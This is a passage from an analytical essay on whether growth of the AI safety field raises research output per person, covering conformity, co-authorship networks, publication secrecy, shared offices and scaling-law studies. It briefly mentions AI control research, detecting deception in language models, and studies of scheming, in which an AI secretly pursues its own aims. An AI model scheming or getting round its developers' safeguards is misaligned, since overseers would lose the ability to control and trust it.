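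People who arrive after the cascade has started add nothing to the group's knowledge. This model therefore supports the worry about conformity much better than Zollman's does, and it suggests that explaining one's reasons is the remedy. When researchers and funders publish why they chose a direction, including their doubts, newcomers can weigh the evidence instead of only copying the choice.

Laboratory experiments mostly confirm that groups waste information in this way, although some people ignore the crowd and go by their own evidence, which helps whoever comes next. According to Zollman's review, in other experiments where networks of people searched for the best of many options, limiting what they saw sometimes improved the result by making them search more widely.

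The review also explains that people left to themselves explore too little because someone who tries an unpromising option loses out if it fails, while everyone benefits if it succeeds. But not everyone in a field needs to be an explorer. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated research as a search across an unknown landscape and found that mavericks made followers more productive. They considered a mixture of the two ideal in many areas of research. On this view, the Iterators whom AI safety organisations mostly want to hire are useful as long as enough other people keep finding new approaches for them to work on.

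### When a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists affected their areas of research. The scientists' collaborators published less in those areas afterwards, consistent with Azoulay and Graff Zivin's earlier study of what co-authors lose when a star scientist dies. But papers by people who had never worked with the star increased by about 8%. These papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

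Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star's leadership. If so, a field can contain many people with different ideas who don't pursue them in areas where a prominent person is active. Some of the newcomers presumably moved from other topics, so not all of the increase is extra research. The study also compares areas before and after a death, not large fields with small ones. A growing field may acquire more leading figures, and outsiders who are unwelcome in one area could then try another. It could also keep the same few leaders while more people defer to them.

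### Would thousands of researchers explore more?

In 2022, Kat Woods and Amber Dawn Ace wrote that it was too early to despair of solving alignment, because so few people had tried. They estimated that about 150 people worked full time on technical AI safety, up from about five a decade earlier, and thought the field probably needed tens of thousands for several decades. They argued that most important discoveries come after thousands of scientists have spent years without making progress, and that one of the new researchers might be a year away from the crucial insight.

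A commenter replied that adding large numbers of people is a poor way to solve hard problems. A company with a difficult technical problem gives it to its best people and supports them well, and would almost never succeed by assigning 10,000 people to it. The commenter expected 10,000 alignment researchers to pursue measures of success that had little to do with progress, as cognitive psychologists had pursued statistically significant results. Several leading researchers had also complained in interviews that their environment had become worse for thinking as people with less background arrived.

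The commenter also claimed that the number of promising new research directions had fallen over the previous five years, while the community had grown a great deal. Another reader disagreed, seeing rapid growth in new groups and research agendas. The commenter accepted that there were many new groups but thought that almost all their agendas were at least five years old, sometimes under a new name.

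Someone defending the post offered several explanations for a shortage of new agendas. Newcomers had learned to defer to experts and to believe they needed close mentoring. The first people to join a field may be unusually talented. Newcomers could also join an existing agenda, which is easier than starting one and wasn't an option for the first researchers. Finally, the defender suspected that the commenter's friends had become more pessimistic about alignment in general, so any new idea now looked unpromising to them.

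Deference and the ease of joining an existing agenda could both become bigger problems as the community grows. If later arrivals are less talented than earlier ones, average productivity would fall without anyone already there becoming less productive. And if people have just become more pessimistic, there may have been no decline at all.

The defender also objected to the comparison with a company, since ten thousand people could work in hundreds of small organisations rather than one, as founders of start-ups do. The defender argued that nobody thinks having more start-ups leads to less innovation.

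The commenter answered that some start-up communities do discourage innovation. The ones they had seen in Germany and around universities seemed to encourage people to conform and chase the same indicators of success. Where start-ups do well, it is partly because money roughly measures success in the long run, so thousands of people can work towards it separately. Alignment has no such simple measure. The commenter thought most newcomers were confused about what the problem was, and many ended up doing work that made AI more capable and calling that work alignment.

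This is the commenter's best argument, because it applies to the priority rule as well. A founder whose odd idea makes money doesn't need other founders to approve of it, but a researcher with an odd idea about alignment has to persuade the people who award grants and jobs. If those people share the same assumptions, crowding will make researchers compete harder to do what the funders already like, instead of pushing anyone towards the neglected approaches.

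The commenter's example from outside research is weaker. More countries and scientists were able to experiment during the Covid-19 pandemic than in any earlier one, yet the commenter says countries' policies were more alike. Another reader pointed out that Sweden had avoided lockdowns. A health minister who departs from other countries' policies also risks being blamed for many deaths, and so has a much stronger reason to conform than most researchers do.

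As the field grows, pressure to conform could easily reduce exploration per researcher, but it would have to be extreme to reduce the total. Suppose 30 of the 150 researchers in 2022, or 20%, were developing their own approaches. A field of 10,000 would have fewer such people only if the proportion fell below 0.3%. In general, their number rises as long as each doubling of the field cuts their proportion by less than half.

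The two sides ended up closer than they began. The defender agreed the field couldn't yet make good use of 10,000 people, and the commenter thought some way of organising research would allow the field to grow much further.

### The pull of easy problems

In late 2024 John Wentworth, one of the people Soares had named as setting off in a new direction, gave a different reason for pessimism. He argued that alignment researchers had drifted towards problems that are easy to make progress on and away from those that must be solved for humanity to survive. He compared them to the man in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. In his account, most people who attempt the hard problems have no results to show, so they leave or find a reason to work on something easier, while those with visible results get funding and attract newcomers.

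Such selection can change a field quickly. Suppose 100 researchers are split evenly between hard and easy problems. Each year, 80% of those on easy problems and 20% of those on hard ones get enough results to keep their funding. After one year, 40 people remain on easy problems and 10 on hard ones. After two years, 32 and 2 remain, so the share working on hard problems has fallen from 50% to about 6%, although nobody has changed their mind about what matters.

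If the field starts with 200 people instead, four are still working on hard problems after two years, the same share as in the smaller field. The drift comes from how funders judge success, so growth doesn't by itself make it worse. But if more applicants make grants harder to get, and only 5% of those working on hard problems keep their funding each year, probably none of the hundred who started on them will still be there after two years. The larger field would then do less work on hard problems than the smaller one.

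People also disagree about whether the drift is harmful. Many researchers believe that experiments on present systems will help with later ones, and solving an easy problem may be a step towards solving a hard one. The 2022 commenter thought there was a good case for such work but doubted it would do much about existential risk.

If the commenter is right about conformity, researchers should be concentrated on a few topics. One way to measure concentration is to square each topic's share of researchers, add up the squares and divide one by the total, which gives the effective number of topics. For ten equally popular topics, this is ten. If one topic has 55% of the researchers and nine others have 5% each, it is only about three, so a longer list of topics needn't mean more variety. Wentworth's complaint could be true even if the effective number were high, because researchers might be evenly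 spread over many easy problems. Testing that complaint requires judging which problems are hard and matter most.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. By McAleese's figures, 600 technical researchers worked at about 70 organisations in 2025, an average of about nine each, so the field has grown more as a collection of small organisations than as one large one. The number of MATS mentors has also grown about fivefold, which gives newcomers more people to learn from. But neither figure shows whether these organisations and mentors are working on different things.

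At least one substantial approach has appeared since the 2022 exchange. Researchers now study control, an approach that Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, set out in late 2023. It means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it were trying to get round its developers' safeguards. One new approach is weak evidence about the rate per researcher, but it does count against the idea that growth had stopped new directions from appearing.

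Employers' preference for Iterators fits both complaints better, since experiments on established lines of research are more likely to give visible results. Employers may have this preference because they already have more good directions than they can pursue, or because new directions are hard to judge.

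## Who works with whom in AI safety

A newcomer's new idea makes other researchers more productive only if they learn about it. When someone publishes a better way to detect deception in a language model, it helps the people who read the paper, run the code or discuss the method with that person. The rest of the field doesn't benefit unless one of those people tells others about it.

A researcher's effective community is the people whose work they read, use or discuss. These links can be one-way, since hundreds of people may follow a famous researcher who has heard of only a few of them. The community can also include people outside the field, such as a statistician whose methods everybody uses. Doubling the number of researchers in a field can leave everyone's effective community unchanged. When universities got e-mail, effective communities grew without any new researchers.

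### Why counting pairs misleads

One argument for a strong network effect is based on the number of possible connections between people. N people can form N(N−1)/2 pairs. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives technical headcounts of 300 for 2022 and 600 for 2025, which make 44,850 and 179,700 possible pairs. If every pair were equally valuable, doubling the field would quadruple the total benefit and double the benefit per person, which corresponds to a β of about 2.

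But keeping up with a colleague's work takes time. Suppose nobody can keep up with more than 30 people.

| Size of field | Possible pairs | Pairs who keep up with each other | Colleagues per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 465 | 465 | 30 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 4,500 | 30 |
| 600 | 179,700 | 9,000 | 30 |

Until the community reaches 31 people, each new arrival gives everyone another colleague. After that, the number of possible pairs keeps rising quickly, but each person still has 30 colleagues.

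A researcher who works with 30 colleagues can choose better ones in a larger field. Those 30 can be the most useful tenth of a field of 300, or the most useful twentieth of a field of 600. If usefulness is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of half the average, the chosen 30 are about 8% more useful in the larger field. If a quarter of a researcher's output depends on them, output rises by 2%, which corresponds to a β of about 1.03. Even this gain assumes that researchers can tell which 30 colleagues are the most useful, but many follow the people they trained with.

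The same limit applies to how much a newcomer can help others. A researcher who already follows 30 people has to drop one to follow the newcomer, and so gains only the difference in value between the newcomer's work and the dropped person's.

### The co-authors of 200 papers

It is hard to observe who reads whom, but two studies have mapped who writes papers with whom. In *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of social science PhD students mapped the co-authors of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They chose the papers by hand to capture what people in the field regard as its canon. They began with landmark papers, added others from forums, social media and prominent researchers' publication lists, and compared the result with four expert reading lists.

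The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single network, in which a chain of co-authors connects any two people. Academics and company researchers formed separate clusters within it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were much more central, meaning they had more links to other well-connected institutions. The students concluded that the companies' research was relatively insular.

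People with more than one affiliation seemed to keep the network connected. They made up less than 10% of authors but over 60% of the top quarter for betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest chain between two others. Most of them had changed jobs mid-career.

The method partly guarantees this result. Someone with only one paper can't connect other people, because their coauthors are already linked to each other. They also usually have only one affiliation in the data. There are about nine different authors for every paper, so most authors probably appear just once. The few with several papers would tend to have both more affiliations and higher betweenness, even if changing jobs did nothing to connect people. A fairer test would compare authors with the same number of papers.

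Co-authorship can also overstate contact. A paper with 50 authors links 1,225 pairs of people, many of whom may never have spoken. The students gave each of those pairs a seventh of the weight of the pair on a two-author paper, but the 50-author paper still counts 175 times as much in total.

The students asked readers to find mistakes. One reader noted that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and thought that 400 to 500 could be collected from the lists kept by training programmes and similar organisations. These programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, and fellows may list their graduate school as their affiliation, so universities may look more central than they are. The students said they would check this and planned to repeat the analysis with more papers.

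Another reader suggested studying citations. The students had considered this, but found co-authorship easier to interpret and were more interested in collaboration than in influence. Leaving out citations matters for effective communities, because a company's staff may write only with each other and still be widely read outside the company.

### The divide between safety and ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined the links between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies harms such as bias in systems already in use. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences since 2020 for safety and ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% contained only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and 9% both. The main network covered the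 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

In this network, 83% of links joined people on the same side of the divide. If people had ignored the divide when choosing co-authors, about half of the links would have done so. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers.

These percentages probably exaggerate the separation. Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of the authors in the network as having used keywords from both subjects. The three percentages are exactly consistent with there being only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these authors out or assigned each of them to one group. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the two subjects.

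Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect safety and ethics research. To see how much of this was due to the divide between the two fields, they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors and repeated their measurements.

| | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest safety–ethics chains passing through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
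| Shortest safety–ethics chains passing through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five links of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

(The paper's abstract credits 5% of papers with more than 85% of the connections, but its results give a figure like this for authors.)

The first two rows hardly change when the labels are random, so the concentration comes mostly from a few people having very many co-authors and would appear however the network was divided. The last row is better evidence of a divide, though a modest one. Even with random labels, nearly four fifths of pairs were more than five links apart or unconnected, so most of these researchers were far apart in the network whatever they worked on.

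The study leaves out preprints and forum posts, and Roytburg and Miller accept that people who never write together may still read each other. They think safety and ethics researchers would both gain from closer contact. Interpretability could help ethics researchers audit algorithms, and ethics researchers' knowledge of how to involve the public in design could help in deciding what values an AI system should follow. If Roytburg and Miller are right, safety researchers could gain useful colleagues without the field growing.

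Disagreement helps explain the distance between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. Some ethics researchers believe that concern about extinction takes money and attention away from people AI already harms, and some engineers find their recommendations too vague to build into a system. People who disagree this much about the problem may get less from each other's papers than the overlap in topics suggests.

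### Research that stays inside companies

Another barrier is that researchers at AI companies can't always publish what they find. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting publication around 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff looked for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look, and people avoided projects they might not be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

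These accounts are anonymous and come from people who left one company. If they are typical, company research reaches fewer people than its quality warrants, and what gets out gives a misleading picture. Suppose a company employs 100 of a field's 600 researchers. A result it keeps to itself can help at most 99 researchers besides the one who found it, and some of the 500 outside may spend months rediscovering it.

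A researcher who moves from a university to such a company joins the effective communities of their new colleagues, but may drop out of the effective communities of people who used to read their work. The field may still gain from the move, because the new colleagues build the most capable systems and can apply the researcher's work directly.

### MIRI's decision not to publish

Nate Soares explained in the *2018 Update* (2018) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that most new results would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety.

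One reason was that an insight into making AI systems safe might also help people make them more capable, and it was hard to tell in advance which insights would. Researchers noticed that they were holding back from ideas they hadn't yet checked for danger. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy, they could have an idea, share it with colleagues and worry about publication later.

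Soares also thought outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's laboratory journals, which most physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas in them into a few equations. Few machine-learning researchers used MIRI's earlier results, and explaining half-formed ideas took time away from improving them.

MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit, raise money, get feedback and work with outsiders, and other people might waste time rediscovering its results. But it still expected its research to speed up overall.

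Whether secrecy helps the field depends on how many outsiders would have used the work. Suppose that secrecy makes ten researchers 20% more productive, a gain equal to two extra people, and that publishing would make each outside user 5% more productive. Secrecy is then better for the field if there are fewer than 40 such users, and worse if there are more. It could have been a sensible choice when hardly anybody else worked on MIRI's questions, but the field would lose more from it as more people took them up.

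Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main non-public project had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether the cause was how MIRI had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. The failure is weak evidence about secrecy, since the project might have failed in public too. But outsiders might have found a flaw sooner, which would have saved some of the three years MIRI spent on the project.

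In 2018 MIRI also expected extra people to help with its new research. Only an unusual kind of mathematician had been able to speed up its earlier work, but it thought excellent engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work. This claim was about helpers, so it is compatible with Soares's later argument that the efforts of research leaders don't add together. But because the work was private, outsiders could not judge whether the engineers had sped it up.

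### The case for and against insularity

Plenty of AI safety research is public but still doesn't reach many people outside the community. As Transformer tells it, most academics long regarded worries about existential risk as fringe, so the people who had them built their own training programmes, funders and forums. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of this community.)

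The main argument for a close community is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than a stranger, whom he would have to vet.

People who live and work together may mistake agreement for evidence. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream literature and reinvent its methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the recent surge of interest in the field misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Critics of research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, have noted that a small, overlapping group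 of authors wrote most of the papers claiming to find it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes similar concerns from an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation. The 2026 paper proposes making researchers share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims.

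Formal review probably becomes more useful as a field grows. In a field of 30 researchers, it mostly causes delay, because people who know an author have some idea how far to trust a new result. In a field of 600, most readers don't know the author. If 40 of them each need five hours to check a paper, they spend 200 hours on it. Three competent reviewers could check it for all of them in 15 hours if they took the time, but many reviewers at the large conferences evidently don't.

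David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why AI safety researchers outside universities didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write papers for those venues, and that they were too busy. The first reason tends to reinforce itself, because outsiders who never see the work are unlikely to become worth talking to about it.

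### Forums and conferences

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 preprints for *Understanding AI alignment research*. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work in preprints, so someone who followed only one of them would have missed much of the other kind of work.

Kirchner and colleagues thought the emphasis on speed had left the research scattered and hard for beginners to navigate. A forum may therefore be more useful to people who already know whom to read. Knowing existing members also helps people who want to post. According to Transformer, the Alignment Forum's moderators require new members to earn the trust of existing ones, and a job in alignment is not enough.

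Forum posts usually had one author or a small team, while some preprints had more than 60 authors. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the forum's speed discourages large collaborations, but they note that the forum was slow to add a way to list several authors.

Conferences can still introduce people to each other, but they are no longer the main way to hear about results. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on social media beforehand. Roytburg and Miller want some conferences to hold joint sessions that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together, though they have no evidence that this would raise anyone's output.

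### Shared offices

Some funders and organisations have tried to bring people together by offering shared workspace. Lightcone Infrastructure ran an office in Berkeley from August 2021 to March 2023, which 500 to 600 people used, including guests. According to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, it cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors, plus about $75,000 a year in staff time, for a total of about $1.4 million a year. If 100 people worked there regularly and each cost $200,000 a year to employ, the office had to make them about 7% more productive to pay for itself, or less if they would otherwise have needed to rent desks elsewhere.

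Nobody measured whether it did. One organiser thought that few new projects had come from collaborations in the office, except between people who already had a long history. In the weeks before announcing the closure, this organiser interviewed the heads of three resident organisations and 13 other people, and learned of some positive effects the organiser hadn't known about. The other organiser had heard from many alignment researchers that they thought more clearly away from Berkeley, but didn't know whether their work was also better. This organiser also regretted giving in to social pressure to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward.

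Lightcone closed the office because its organisers had lost confidence in the wider community and no longer wanted to help it grow indiscriminately, not because the office had failed to make people productive. Their confidence fell especially after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to effective altruism.

A similar office in London, described in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, opened in September 2023 and has housed Apollo Research, several training programmes and many independent researchers. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs says she met the company's first full-time research hire at the office. In LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind praises a paper that two of his MATS scholars produced while working there. An anonymous member quoted in LISA's *Testimonials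 Individual Researchers* felt more productive there.

LISA collected these comments to show the value of its office, and people who found it useless had little reason to write one. Nanda's scholars also shared a mentor and a programme, so they might have written the same paper elsewhere.

Working closely with a few people seems to help researchers more than sharing a building with a hundred. During the pandemic, many MIRI researchers lived and worked together in smaller groups in rural areas, and found that research went faster, with quicker feedback and more willingness to change direction. The biggest change was giving up the project that had failed. These benefits are again the researchers' own impression, but they are consistent with Lightcone's experience and with Waldinger's finding that losing department colleagues did professors no measurable harm.

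### Whose community a newcomer enlarges

Newcomers probably help each other most. Two fellows who start in the same month can each add the other to their effective community without dropping anyone. A senior researcher with no spare time gains only from someone more useful than the people they already follow, and a beginner is seldom that useful except to the mentor whose experiments they run.

The effect of a newcomer also depends on the topic they choose. If only eight people work on a problem, they can all keep up with a ninth person's work, even if the field has 600 members. A newcomer to a topic with hundreds of researchers will have to compete for readers. Small topics can therefore still benefit from growth after the field has become too large for everyone to follow everyone else.

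Established researchers are most likely to gain from newcomers who bring something their colleagues lack. Someone who arrives from machine learning or AI ethics and stays in touch with former colleagues can tell each group which of the other's results are worth reading. If two groups of 30 don't read each other's work, a newcomer known to both could help 60 people instead of 30. But the newcomer has to divide their time between the groups, and a new employee of an AI company may not be free to tell outsiders what they most need to know.

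## Output per researcher as whole fields grow

A newcomer may help all eight colleagues on a small topic, or compete with hundreds of people on a large one. To find the net effect, we need to know how the output of whole fields changes as they grow. Several groups have tried to measure this, mostly by counting papers.

### Six new fields

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, followed six subjects from their beginnings. They searched publication databases by keyword and citation, and counted each year's new publications and new authors (people publishing on the subject for the first time). They then fitted

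new publications = C × (new authors)^α

where C is a constant. If α is above 1, publications per new author rise when more people arrive.

| Field | α | Publications per new author when the number of new authors doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing, from about 1994–95 | 1.37 | up 29% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | up 25% |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.28 | up 21% |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | up 9% |
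| Quantum computing, earlier | 1.00 | the same |
| H5N1 influenza (bird flu) | 0.87 | down 9% |
| Prions, the proteins that cause mad cow disease | 0.78 | down 14% |

Bettencourt and colleagues took an exponent above 1 as a sign of new opportunities, and one below 1 as typical of a dying subject. "Dying" may describe prion research, which was short of money by the late 1990s, but research on bird flu was growing fast when they wrote. They might have expected theoretical physics to have the highest exponents, since a new group needs little equipment. They suggested that intense funding and media attention gave the two technological fields higher exponents.

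α relates output to the number of newcomers, whereas the scaling exponent β relates it to the total number of researchers in the field. The two are equal if newcomers are always the same share of the field, but otherwise they can be very different. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who never leave and who each write one paper a year. In the first year 100 people join, and the intake rises by ten a year until 200 join in the eleventh. Papers rise from 1,100 to 2,650 a year, or 2.4 times, while the intake only doubles. This gives an α of 1.27, almost the same as in inflation research, although β is exactly 1. Something like this may have happened in inflation research, where the total number of authors grew in nearly a straight line for more than 20 years.

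A sudden rush of newcomers has the opposite effect. If the intake in this example doubles in a single year, papers rise by only 18% and α is about 0.24, even though no researcher has become less productive. Bird flu research, which took off after the first human cases in 1997, may be a real case of this.

The rise in output per author in quantum computing may have had a cause other than the field's growth. In the mid-1990s Peter Shor and Lov Grover published algorithms that would let a quantum computer solve certain problems much faster than an ordinary one, and physicists carried out the first experimental demonstrations. These discoveries probably attracted people to the field and gave each of them more to write about. The number of authors and the output per author would then have risen together even if the newcomers did nothing for their colleagues.

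More papers per person also don't mean faster progress. Cosmic strings and inflation were rival explanations of features of the universe, and by 2008 precise measurements favoured inflation. Yet research on cosmic strings also had an exponent above 1, meaning that papers per person rose as the field grew.

### Is there a critical mass?

The same research group studied a possible critical mass for a scientific field. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) mapped co-authorship in eight fields. At first, authors form small, separate groups. As the field grows, people write papers with members of other groups, until chains of co-authors connect most of the field.

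This can happen quite suddenly. If links form at random and people average less than one co-author each, a chain of co-authors starting from any one person soon ends. Above an average of one, some chains keep going and connect much of the network. Real co-authors form tight clusters, so connecting the clusters takes more links. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, found that fields joined up when the average author had between 1.7 and 4 co-authors. The table gives each field's number of authors at that point, taken from an earlier version of the work, *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*.

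| Field | Authors when the field joined up (2015) | Earlier estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 18 | – |
| Prions | 61 | 60 |
| Cosmological inflation | 114 | 121 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 157 | – |
| Quantum computing | 171 | 171 |
| Cosmic strings | 228 | 178 |
| String theory | 915 | 79 |
| Nanotechnology | 1,460 | 5,605 |
| Sustainability science | 6,285 | 5,054 |

These numbers are too far apart to suggest a critical mass for any other field, and two of them changed greatly between versions.

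Some fields never form one large connected group. Bettencourt and colleagues found that cold fusion, their example of "pathological" science, apparently didn't, despite hundreds of publications. *Scale-free identity* (2024) reports that three respectable subjects, economic sociology, social network analysis and web science, didn't either, although their networks grew denser. In *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018), 22 of 50 research topics became densely connected and nine showed little or no sign of forming one large group.

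Separate groups of researchers may also appear to join partly because of when the data start. According to *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations*, most fields have one large connected group from very early on, but it seems to emerge later because the data leave out earlier papers. Two people who wrote a paper together the year before the data begin look unconnected until they write another.

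Even a real transition may not make researchers more productive. Quantum computing researchers formed one connected network at 171 authors, but the field's exponent α stayed at 1.00 until about 1,000 new authors were arriving each year. Prion researchers formed one at 61 authors, and their field had the lowest exponent of the six. AI safety has probably passed this kind of critical mass, since more than 95% of the authors in the PhD students' map of 200 papers belonged to one network, but that isn't evidence that its researchers get more done.

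### Larger institutions

Comparing thousands of research institutions gives much more data than comparing six fields. *The Emergence of Heterogeneous Scaling in Research Institutions* (Burghardt, He and colleagues, 2020) used almost ten million papers in computer science, physics, mathematics and sociology. It measured an institution's size by the number of authors who had ever worked there. The exponent for papers was almost exactly 1 across institutions at one date, and the exponents for individual institutions as they grew also centred on 1. Some institutions gained or lost more output per person than chance would explain, but the overall effect was small.

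The number of pairs of co-authors grew faster, with an average exponent of about 1.2. Each researcher therefore had about 15% more co-authors after the institution doubled in size, mainly because teams grew. Larger teams make individual publication lists longer even when the institution produces no more papers. For example, ten researchers who each write one paper alone produce ten papers. If they work in pairs and each pair writes two, the total is still ten, but each researcher is now listed on two papers.

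More co-authors could still help a little. In the earlier model of collaborators who encourage one another's efforts, someone with five collaborators produced 11% more than they would alone. If they had 15% more collaborators, their output would rise by less than 2%, which would be very hard to detect in these data.

*Growth, Impact, Productivity, and Scaling in Research Institutions* (He, Burghardt and colleagues, 2018) also found that productivity per researcher didn't depend on the institution's size, but that papers from larger institutions had more impact. This could be a real benefit of size, or it could be because large institutions attract better researchers or because researchers tend to cite their colleagues.

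Italian universities offer a cleaner comparison, because national rules left them little room to compete for staff. All professors had the same teaching load, their pay didn't depend on merit, and the government distributed most university funding by size and activity. *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity* (Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo, 2012) covers about 39,500 scientists in 183 fields at 77 of these universities from 2004 to 2008. It measures output by citations, compares each paper with others on the same subject from the same year, and divides the credit among co-authors.

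Abramo and colleagues first checked whether the best or the least active scientists were concentrated in large or small groups. They drew no conclusion about the 59 fields where this may have been the case. In 106 of the remaining 124 fields, they found no clear link between group size and productivity. In the other 18, larger groups did better. With their lenient threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about six such results, so some of the 18 are probably real.

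In organic chemistry, one of the 18, most of the gain came between the smallest quarter of groups and the next quarter. Abramo and colleagues had expected this pattern, in which a group stops benefiting from new members after the first few, because most papers have few authors from the same university. But the test only compared groups above the median size with those below it, often with about 50 universities per field, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

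Like the studies of lost and arriving colleagues, these comparisons would miss any benefit that reached everyone in a field equally.

### Larger cities

Cities seem to show a much stronger effect. *On Scaling of Scientific Knowledge Production in U.S. Metropolitan Areas* (Nomaler, Frenken and Heimeriks, 2014) compared the scientific papers and populations of 923 urban areas. It found that the number of papers scales with population with an exponent of 1.78, or 1.68 when medium-sized cities get more weight. At 1.78, a city with ten times the population publishes about 60 times as many papers.

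These exponents relate papers to residents, not to researchers. If the larger city also has 60 times as many researchers, researchers in both cities publish the same amount on average. An earlier study that Nomaler and colleagues cite found an exponent of 1.34 for research and development jobs. Dividing 1.68 by 1.34 would suggest an exponent of about 1.25 for papers relative to researchers, but those jobs are in private companies, while universities write many of the papers. Nomaler and colleagues had no count of each city's scientists and warned against concluding that scientists do better in large cities. Large cities may instead produce more papers because staff prefer to live there or because governments give those cities more money.

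The pattern isn't very regular either. Ames, Iowa, which has about 80,000 people and a state university, produced about 16,000 papers in 13 years. The New York area produced 253,000, a third of what the formula predicts. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) found that the exponent for patents in England and Wales depended strongly on the smallest size of town included. An exponent for AI safety could likewise depend on whether the data include the years when the field had only a few dozen people.

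### Differences in size and growth over time

All the city results, and Abramo and colleagues' results for universities, compare places of different sizes at one time, so they don't necessarily show what happens when one place grows. Suppose a field of 100 people produces 100 units of work a year, and a field of 400 produces 800 because its subject is easier. Comparing the two gives an exponent of 1.5. If both fields then double in size and output, the comparison still gives 1.5, even though growth hasn't made anyone more productive.

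*Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) found that this happens with real cities. As an individual city grows, it usually doesn't follow the line that fits all cities at one date.

Following one place over time has its own problem, because other things change too. Between 2001–03 and 2004–08, Italian universities gained a net 3,914 researchers, and yearly publications per researcher rose by 20.6%, according to *A national-scale cross-time analysis of university research performance* (2018). If the staff grew by about a tenth, this would imply a β of about 3, meaning that doubling the number of researchers would increase output eightfold. It is more likely that something else raised publications per researcher. For example, Italy held its first national research assessment between 2004 and 2006, which gave universities a reason to publish more.

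For AI safety, the most useful data would follow many topics as they grew at different rates.

### Price's law and the average newcomer

Average output per researcher doesn't show how widely researchers differ. Price's law, named after the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, holds that the square root of the number of authors in a field write half of its papers. Ten people would write half the papers in a field of 100, and 100 people would do so in a field of 10,000. If the number of papers per leading author stayed the same as the field grew, total output would grow only with the square root of the field's size, a β of 0.5.

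Price's law fits real data badly. Nicholls tested it in 1988 on 50 sets of publication data and found that the top group, whose size is the square root of the number of authors, wrote considerably less than half of the papers. Other studies suggest that about 15% of authors write half of the papers. In a field of 600, that means 90 people, while Price's law gives 24. If the 15% share stays the same as a field grows, the number of very productive people grows with it, and output per head needn't fall.

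Output is still very unequal. In the Italian data, 23% of scientists accounted for 77% of the impact, and 17% published nothing in five years. That 23% had about 3.3 times the average impact per person, and everyone else had about 0.3 times. A funder who hires many people at random from such a population can expect the average impact per hire, but any one hire will probably contribute much less. Because the average is too high an estimate for most people and too low for a few, a person deciding whether to join should consider which group they are likely to be in.

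This inequality also makes β hard to measure. Suppose a field of 300 gains 300 newcomers, both groups are random draws from a population like the Italian one, and nobody affects anyone else's output. The true β is then 1, but one group will usually have more of the highly productive people by chance. The measured β has a standard error of about 0.08, so it could easily be 0.9 or 1.1, even with a perfect measure of everyone's work.

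### An invented model with gains and losses

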